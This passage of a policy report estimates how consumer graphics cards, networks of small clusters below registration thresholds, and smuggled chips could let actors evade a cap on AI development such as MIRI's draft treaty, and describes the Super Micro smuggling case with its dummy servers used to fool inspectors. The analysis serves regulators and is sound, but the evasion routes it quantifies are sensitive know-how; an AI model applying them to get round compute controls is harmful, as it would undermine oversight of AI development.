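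K3.1 Pro is nearly three times as large. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculates that it needs 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and about 1.4 at 4 bits, and concludes that a single machine with consumer cards basically cannot run it. At 1.4 terabytes it would fill 44 cards, or 49 if its file is as big as K3's, which is larger than 4 bits per parameter would require. The model also needs working memory that grows with the length of the text it has read, so an agent that reads a large body of code might need several more cards.

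Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 838 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, or 0.42 H100e. The 49 cards total about 21 H100e, above the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed threshold of 16. If that rule counted gaming cards, anyone running the best open model on them in one place would have to register.

Someone could stay under the threshold by using machines with a lot of memory but little computing speed. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory available to its graphics processor. Four of these would hold K3's file with room to spare, and their rated speed is far below 16 H100e. They would also be fast enough to use, because K3.1 Pro activates only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). At 4 bits per parameter, that is 52 GB to read per token. Each machine reads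 819 GB a second, so four in a chain could produce at most 16 tokens a second for one conversation.

That is enough for a patient user but for very little research. Running nonstop, such a chain would produce at most 1.4 million tokens a day for one conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a price of $10 per million output tokens. At that price, the day's output is worth $14, compared with the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400. The comparison is rough, because the $2,400 also paid for text that the agents read and one set of machines can serve several conversations at once, but the difference is more than a hundredfold.

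### One model across many homes, or many copies

Volunteers could pool their graphics cards over the internet, with each card holding a slice of a big model. This works but is slow. A model computes each token by passing intermediate results through its layers in order, and it cannot start the next token until it has finished the last. If the layers are in different houses, the results have to cross the internet from card to card for every token, and the delays add up.

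If 49 homes each held one forty-ninth of K3.1 Pro and a message took 25 milliseconds to get from one home to the next, every token would spend about 1.2 seconds in transit. The graphics cards would need about 0.03 seconds to read the weights, so the network would produce 0.8 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured 77 tokens a second from the hosted service, roughly a hundred times as fast. A 10,000-token answer would take about two minutes in the data center and three and a half hours across the homes.

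Measured speeds are in the same range. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk, Dettmers and colleagues, 2022) split a 176-billion-parameter model across several servers. Fourteen small servers in Europe and North America, connected over the internet, produced about 0.8 tokens a second, and three powerful servers on a fast local network produced about 1.7. Later versions of the software reached up to 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. More bandwidth at home would not help much, because the intermediate results sent between servers are small and most of the time is spent waiting for them to arrive.

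A pooled network can process other conversations while it waits, so its total output may be reasonably high even when each conversation is very slow. This suits jobs with many independent parts, such as generating practice problems, but not an agent that has to write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

The alternative is to give every home a complete copy of a smaller model. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 4 bits, which leaves half of an RTX 5090's 32 GB free for working memory. The card has to read all the weights for each token, which limits one conversation to about 110 tokens a second. The homes would exchange only instructions and results, so a thousand cards would do nearly a thousand times the work of one.

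Models that fit on consumer hardware are weaker than frontier models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance from a year earlier or less. If that pattern has held, models on home computers are about as good as the best closed models of late 2025. Benchmarks may also understate how far small models trail larger ones on long research projects, since an agent that makes slightly more mistakes per step is much less likely to finish a job of several hundred steps.

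### How much of the world's stock could take part

Analysts use sales to estimate how many gaming cards are in use. Manufacturers shipped 11.8 million desktop graphics cards in the first quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research figures reported in Mujtaba's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%*. The firm expects the number in use to reach 183 million within its 2024–2029 forecast period. The two figures are consistent if a card stays in use for about four years. Both exclude laptops, game consoles and Apple's computers.

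The 183 million cards would amount to 77 million H100e if they were all RTX 5090s, but most are much slower. The RTX 5060, a current mid-range card, is rated at about 0.08 H100e, and many cards in use are older. At 0.08 each, the whole stock is about 15 million H100e. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million specialized AI chips in the world, so on paper gamers own computing power of the same order as the AI industry's.

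Very little of it could do AI research. The RTX 5060 has 8 GB of memory, too little for a 32-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits. A card with 16 GB can run a model with perhaps 20 billion parameters. If one card in ten has at least 16 GB, and these cards average 0.15 H100e, that leaves 18 million cards with a total of 2.7 million H100e. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true total could easily be double or half that.

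These cards also belong to millions of separate people, who would have to agree to take part. The best evidence on how many would comes from Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. When it turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. At the peak, about 280,000 graphics cards were working at the same time, according to *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale to predict dramatic spike opening and cryptic pockets across the proteome* (Zimmerman et al., 2021). That is about 0.15% of today's 183 million cards. The figure already excludes computers that were switched off or busy with a game.

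Few causes are as popular as fighting a pandemic during one, so a project to evade an AI law would more likely attract about as many volunteers as Folding@home had before 2020. That was roughly a tenth as many as it had during the pandemic, or fewer. The project would also have trouble recruiting in public without the regulator noticing.

People commit far more graphics cards to a network when they are paid than when they volunteer. Until September 2022, owners of graphics cards could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by repeatedly performing a calculation called a hash. At its peak the network performed roughly 1,000 trillion hashes a second, and a good gaming card of the time performed about 60 million. The network was therefore the equivalent of about 17 million such cards, nearly a tenth of the current stock. Many of the cards were in warehouses that miners had filled for the purpose,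 so the number of home computers involved was lower.

The table applies these shares to the cards that have enough memory. The last column treats 40 H100e as equal to one OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents.

| Pool | Cards | H100e | Daily allotments of 40 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All desktop graphics cards | 183 million | 15 million | 370,000 |
| Cards with at least 16 GB | 18 million | 2.7 million | 69,000 |
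| A tenth of those, for pay | 1.8 million | 275,000 | 6,900 |
| Folding@home's peak share, unpaid | 28,000 | 4,200 | 105 |

Under the production function for AI research, a volunteer network of 4,200 H100e that used half of its chips for experiments would progress at about 3% of the pace of a leading company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 H100e for experiments. The result is the same for any *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, because the network is short of both labor and experiments. Real leading companies have far more chips than this, so 3% is an overestimate.

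The paid network would have more chips than the company in that example, and the same formula gives it about twice the company's pace. But the formula ignores how well the chips can work together. Each card could test ideas only on models that fit in its own memory. If only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, as in the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, a million separate cards would be nearly useless. If small experiments are a good substitute, the paid network would seriously weaken the cap. Groups have trained single models across many sites, but this works better with small data centers than with cards in people's homes.

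Whoever built the paid network would have to finance it. A card that draws 300 watts around the clock uses about a dollar's worth of electricity a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so running 1.8 million of them would cost around $2 million a day, before any profit for their owners. Gaming cards also use more power for the same computing capacity. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts and provides 0.42 H100e, which is about twice the power per H100e of an H100. These costs are minor for a single owner. A hidden sponsor, however, would find the payments much harder to conceal than the computing, so a regulator looking for such a network would do better to trace payments than electricity use.

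Most work on verification does not address this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, but they exclude consumer cards and ordinary processors and leave open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. Only one of the eight proposals includes export controls on non-AI chips. Their main finding is still relevant here, because it is that detecting hidden chips is the first of an inspector's tasks to become impossible as the computing needed for a violation falls. An RTX 5090 at full load draws less power than a hair dryer, whereas satellites reliably spot facilities above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100 equivalents) and may miss smaller ones.

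The most practical control may be to build limits into new graphics cards before they are sold. Nvidia makes 90% of desktop graphics cards, according to Mujtaba, so governments could cover most of the market by asking one company. At the current rate of sales, the new cards would take about four years to replace the old ones, and longer if people who wanted unrestricted cards kept theirs.

### What agents have achieved on a single chip

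PostTrainBench tests whether AI agents can do research on very little hardware. The agent gets a small open-weight model and has to raise its scores using one graphics processor for at most ten hours. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports the results in *Import AI 468*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and the best system in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 34.1%, and Claude Fable 5 41.8%. The human baseline is 51.1%, and Clark guessed that an AI system would exceed it before the end of 2026.

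The highest score he reports, 44.7%, belongs to Locus, software from the startup Intology that organizes the work of an existing model. Locus used Opus 5, so the gain of more than ten points came from better software around the same weights. People could improve an open model in the same way, without a training run, after a cap had frozen new releases.

Intology also ran a larger version of the test, in which Locus used more than 4,000 hours of H100 time and scored 51.6%. Its models collectively beat the version that human developers had tuned of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At $2.50 an hour, the chips would have cost about $10,000. By rated speed, about 400 RTX 5090s could do the same amount of computing in a day, which even a volunteer network with few members might manage. The agent doing the research need not be a closed model, since the open-weight GLM-5.2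 scored 42.7% on this version, close to the 44.3% of the closed Claude Opus 4.8.

These results are impressive for so few chips, but they come from a relatively easy kind of research. Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as K3.1 Pro. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 27 GB for this model, which just fits on an RTX 5090. The agents also knew in advance which scores they had to raise, and human engineers had already shown that much better scores were possible. An agent can make a lot of progress on such a task by applying published methods well, but advancing the frontier requires finding methods that nobody has published and checking that they still work on models a thousand times larger.

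The one-processor limit also applies only to the training. Opus 5 ran in a data center, on chips that the ten-hour budget doesn't count. A project confined to home computers would have to run the agent on them too, either by running a large open model slowly or by using a weaker agent.

PostTrainBench stops after one round of improvement, and the model that the agent improves is far too weak to take over the agent's job. In a test closer to a software explosion, agents would improve the model they run on, then use the improved model for the next round. The test would also count all the computing used. If each round on a fixed set of gaming cards took less time than the one before, small projects would be much more worrying than you would expect from their chip counts.

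## Networks of small clusters below a registration threshold

A few servers full of AI chips avoid most of the problems of home computers because they have enough memory for a large model and fast cables between the chips. If a group of servers is small enough, its owner does not have to register it. Someone who spread many such groups across different buildings could have as much computing power as a data center without appearing on any register. Most of the research on this concerns a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a gap that a MIRI researcher later found in it.

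### The draft treaty and its limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous AI development, perhaps for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual calculations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Anyone could keep using models that existed before the treaty, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

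MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits are so low. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. Developers can estimate FLOP in advance. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take, so the drafters chose a number far below what the best models of 2025 needed. It is slightly below what some models near the frontier needed, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The drafters also wanted a margin for better algorithms, since they expected the treaty to take a year or two to come into force. They limited further training because governments cannot recall open-weight models but may be able to stop large improvements to them.

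To enforce these limits, the treaty requires owners to put every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Under the original definition, chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between separate machines carried more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they were networked to work together. Almost no home has an internet connection that fast. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would cross the threshold by accident.

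The threshold also fits the training limits. At half their rated speed, the 16 H100s in one unregistered cluster would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the main limit of 10^24. A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of 16 reliably.

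### How small clusters could train one large model

The treaty already forbade a network of small clusters that trained one model together. But each cluster would look legal, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of a network. The drafters had considered this but thought the internet was too slow for training. Chips that train a model together must update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, with the simplest method, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years.

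Newer methods need much less communication. In one called DiLoCo, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the clusters average their changes. This cuts communication by a factor of 500, with a small loss of quality that grows with the number of clusters. Developers can also compress the messages, in one case by a factor of more than 146.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how far these methods could go. He assumed clusters of at most 16 H100e, ordinary home internet connections and up to two years of training. The simulator multiplies the number of operations by two factors:

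useful training compute = operations performed × *η* × *χ*

The first factor, *η* (eta), covers the loss from the copies drifting apart and the messages being compressed. The second, *χ* (chi), covers the loss from limited memory, because a small cluster cannot hold a very large model and the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. The table gives Rahman's cheapest networks for three thresholds in laws or proposals. "Training compute" already allows for *η*, and the last column is the product of the two factors.

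| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | Clusters | Hardware cost | Useful share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 78% |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 23% |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 8% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because developers often deliberately train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run. On the other hand, Rahman assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good data. He also bases his main estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but applies them to networks with up to 250 times as many. He is confident that such networks could break the thresholds, but much less confident about the numbers above 10^26 FLOP.

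The simulations showed that a threshold based only on speed was too lenient for chips with a lot of memory, because a cluster of them could hold a much larger model and still count as less than 16 H100e. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An owner who exceeds either limit must register. According to the announcement, the second limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many clusters. Rahman's full report, published in May, puts the cost increase at about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

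Both figures are for models well above the treaty's own limit. Rahman's two-cluster network for 10^24 FLOP already complies with the memory limit, so the amendment does not make that violation more expensive. The amendment protects better against someone trying to catch up with the frontier than against someone who wants to exceed the treaty's limit only somewhat.

### What developers have trained over the internet

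*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model known to have been trained this way. The model has 72 billion parameters, and by Rahman's figures its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the treaty's limit. It performs about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, reports no larger model trained on such networks.

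Covenant-72B shows that the method works at this scale, but its network would not have escaped registration. The organizers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s amount to about 18 H100e and have roughly 1,500 GB of memory, so every participant would have exceeded both limits. Training on smaller machines is less advanced. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research reports training a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The network was 63% as efficient as a group of H100s in one place. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the treaty's threshold for requiring approval but only a fortieth of its threshold for banning training.

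A single room of modern chips can do much more. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project's latest run, with pretraining due to finish on December 1. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 racks of Nvidia chips over three months. The racks are equivalent to about 1,800 H100s, and the run's compute is more than five times that of Covenant-72B.

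But internet training is growing quickly. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but that their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is technically possible but doubts that the organizers could obtain enough chips this decade. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27, enough for a frontier run in 2025.

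*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more skeptical, warning that regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep improving. A training run over the internet could break the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's treaty without matching the frontier, since it would need only a little more than twice the compute used for Covenant-72B.

### Why inference loses so little when it is spread out

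Automated researchers can work in separate clusters, as human researchers do in different universities, whereas clusters that train one model have to keep exchanging updates. At 40 H100e for each OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, 6,250 clusters of 16 H100e could supply 2,500 researchers, as many as 100,000 H100e in one data center could. A network almost that large would waste more than nine tenths of its operations if it trained a single model.

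MIRI's threshold is a poor basis for an inference cap. The drafters chose 16 H100e partly because a cluster of that size would need two years to break the training limit, but it could run AI researchers from its first day. Halving the threshold would only double the number of clusters an evader needed. Limiting connection speeds would not help either. Scher and colleagues even suggest slow cables between chips as a way to permit inference while preventing training.

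A small cluster needs enough memory for a good model, so the 1,280 GB limit may be more useful against inference than the limit on speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model of late 2026, takes up at least 1,400 GB and would not fit. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1,000 GB, which would fit with room for working memory. As small models improve, more of the capable models will fit within the limit.

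The researchers would still have to share their results, run experiments and eventually train new models. Results are easy to share because they are mostly text and code. If the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day were spent only on output from K3.1 Pro, at $10 per million tokens, it would buy 240 million tokens, or roughly a gigabyte of text. Sending all of it to the other clusters over a day would take about 0.1 megabits a second, less than 1/200,000 of the treaty's limit of 25 gigabits a second. Combining the results would be harder than sending them, but no harder than in a single data center.

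A network can divide experiments well among its clusters only if each experiment is small. In a week, 16 H100e can perform 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a model with about nine billion parameters on an efficient amount of data. A network could run thousands of these experiments at once. The Marin project gives some idea of how useful they are. Before its main run, the team trained four smaller models to predict how the large one would behave. These tests revealed a problem that could have ruined the training, and the team fixed it. Together the four models took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and one 16-H100e cluster could supply that 1% in roughly three weeks.

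But Marin's team was checking a mostly known recipe. Researchers looking for a new one may need experiments close to the size of the best models, and a small cluster would take years to run each one. As with pooled graphics cards, the network's value therefore depends on how well small experiments can replace large ones, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

### New models are the bottleneck

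The network can improve a model it already has. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt many problems, and a program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into making the attempts, which is inference. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which more than 800 machines across the internet helped improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines making the attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights, and could work from slightly outdated copies of the model.

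The treaty's limit on this kind of training, 10^23 FLOP, is also easier to break than the main limit of 10^24. At the speed the drafters assume, a single unregistered cluster would reach the lower limit in 73 days and the main one in two years. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so it would take longer than 73 days to reach the lower limit, but probably less than two years.

Training a new model from scratch is much harder for the network, especially during a software explosion. Rahman's limit of two years comes from a formula by Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting:

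*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each written as the natural logarithm of the growth factor. When they are high, a developer does better by waiting and then starting a shorter run with better methods. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow software progress to 50% a year, hardware progress to 6% and spending growth to 3%, which gives about two years. At the growth rates of early 2026, the formula gives four and a half months.

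If automated researchers improved software thirtyfold in a year while the other rates stayed low, the longest worthwhile run would last about three and a half months. The network would then need at least seven times as many clusters to train the same model, or about 240 instead of 34 for 10^25 FLOP, and more in practice because efficiency falls as clusters are added. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the network would still make progress, but a project with one large data center could turn the same discoveries into new models sooner. Once trained, a new model would be easy to distribute, since a 1,000 GB file takes less than a day to download at 100 megabits a second.

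### Whether inspectors would find the network

MIRI argues that an evader would find it very hard to keep a training network secret. Governments would locate and register most existing AI chips at the start of the treaty, leaving few to hide. The network would need technicians at every site, and whistleblowers would have legal protection and rewards. Inspectors could make surprise visits, and evidence from one cluster might lead them to the others.

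The argument about chips is the strongest of these because it also applies to inference. At $500,000 per cluster, the 6,250 clusters in the example would cost about $3.1 billion. A private company could not easily hide purchases on that scale, and chips missing from a data center's inventory would attract attention. But clusters of 16 H100e or less are legal to own, and the treaty requires only "reasonable efforts" to track sales of loose chips. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100e in late 2025. If one organization kept 1% of that stock in unregistered clusters, it could supply about 3,900 researchers with 40 H100e each. Barnett argues more generally that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, even when they are a small share of the total.

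MIRI's case for whistleblowers is weaker. The announcement says that a training network would need tens of thousands of clusters, but the largest in Rahman's main results has 4,706. The network for 10^25 FLOP has 34 clusters, or perhaps 170 under the memory limit, and a small, loyal team could maintain that many. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against states, and surprise inspections as moderately effective against both.

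Inference gives whistleblowers and inspectors less to find than training does. The treaty allows people to run existing models, so a technician might install a legal cluster with a legal model and see nothing to report. Inspectors would have to read the model's work to learn that it was doing AI research. Clusters that train together also have to exchange data regularly, whereas an automated researcher could send its results to one person, so finding its cluster would reveal less about the rest of the network.

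The treaty would also ban most research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, wherever it takes place. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett points out that this approach would work far less well if AI systems did the research.

The drafters know that their plan depends on acting before that happens. In August 2025, they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up creating superintelligence much, and that controls on inference would require "more invasive measures". That judgment is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* raises a similar doubt about an agreement that starts during an intelligence explosion. Its author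 sees no fundamental reason why bandwidth limits would slow research once AI can invent algorithms quickly, though the limits might still do so.

Tracking individual chips would therefore do more for an inference cap than looking for connections between clusters. The treaty would track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a registered facility, but this would miss the chips that people already own. Those chips would become obsolete within several years, but a software explosion could be over by then.

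## Chips smuggled into China

The United States already tries to control where AI chips go, but smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them into China. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. Each restriction made smuggling more profitable, and smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged.

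### Counting the chips that leave

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought AI chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3% or 4% of the world's, depending on which Epoch AI estimate of the world total is used. It is about as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. At the top of the range, more than half of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. These numbers cover only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

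Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One was to count chips as they left legitimate supply chains, using indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Twelve cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the H100e total. The Super Micro case involves 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to be missing chips equivalent to 111,000 H100e.

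Epoch AI then corrected this total for allegations that might be false and for unreported smuggling. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. In a rough calculation, the midpoints of these ranges give about 190,000 H100e across the twelve cases, and a 20% discount for inaccurate reporting reduces that to about 153,000. If those are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

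The table repeats the last step with other detection rates. Epoch AI's main text gives a plausible range of 10–80%, but a note to it gives 10–60%. An allotment is again one OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100e | Daily allotments of 40 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 38,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 15,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 | 6,400 |
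| 80% | 190,000 | 4,800 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips, and uncertainty about that rate alone produces nearly the whole range of the simulation's results. Epoch AI based its median estimate of about 25% partly on detection rates for other financial crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

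The true rate could well be lower. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had an enforcement budget of about $55 million. Smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three known cases, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most investigations take years, as a defense lawyer explains in Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, so a count from April 2026 must have missed cases still in progress. In December 2026, insiders told CBS News that the Commerce Department's leaders had obstructed smuggling investigations (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). Any case dropped because of this obstruction would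 be missing from Epoch AI's list unless a journalist found it.

### Counting the chips that arrive

Epoch AI's other method estimates sales inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Using a model from CNAS, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

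For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips themselves instead of using these sellers. Epoch AI guesses that the sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000 chips for the year. For 2024 and 2025 together, the full version of this method gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

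The final estimate of 660,000 is a weighted average of the two simulations. Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging narrowed the range, and the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. The narrower range would be justified if the two methods' errors were independent, but both methods depend heavily on press investigations, and several cases appear in both datasets. If reporters missed the same kind of smuggling in both datasets, the range should be wider than the published one.

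Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended that estimate to 2025. The table uses the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total H100e for both years |
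|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI counts about a quarter to a third more chips each year but nearly 50% more computing power, because it assumes smugglers carried newer models. It thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, each with more computing power than two H100s. The Financial Times had described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market and one of the easiest to find.

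The rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake by CNAS would affect all of them. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. CNAS made one separate check by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

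### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers that Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds around Nvidia's chips. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) accuses three men of conspiring to divert them to China: Wally Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker.

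According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to the company through Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Fortune (2026), citing the indictment, reported that the Southeast Asian company was already Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases. Its purchases over 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion, so most of them must have come after fiscal 2024.

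The front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors have not traced all of them to China. They specify at least $510 million worth that went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price in the case, this would be about 29,000 H100e, or 720 daily allotments. According to the indictment, the front company had no capacity to use or even store so many servers, and most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth went there, or roughly 70,000 to 141,000 H100e.

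The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work. They set some of these up in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. An inspector who tried to enforce an inference cap by counting servers and reading their labels could be fooled in the same way. To catch this trick, the inspector would have to switch the servers on and have the chips do a calculation.

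Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* reports that he made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the smuggling happened, but it does not establish how many of the servers reached China.

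### Smaller shipments in public records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian trade data. The shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts.

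These amounts are tiny compared with the $510 million that prosecutors traced to China over a few weeks in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Dealers told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, so customs records are a poor way to find smuggled chips. The records do show that the trade includes small buyers, some of whom appear in their own government's files.

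### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was "no evidence" that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some might be going there. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to install software that tracks where its products are, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026).

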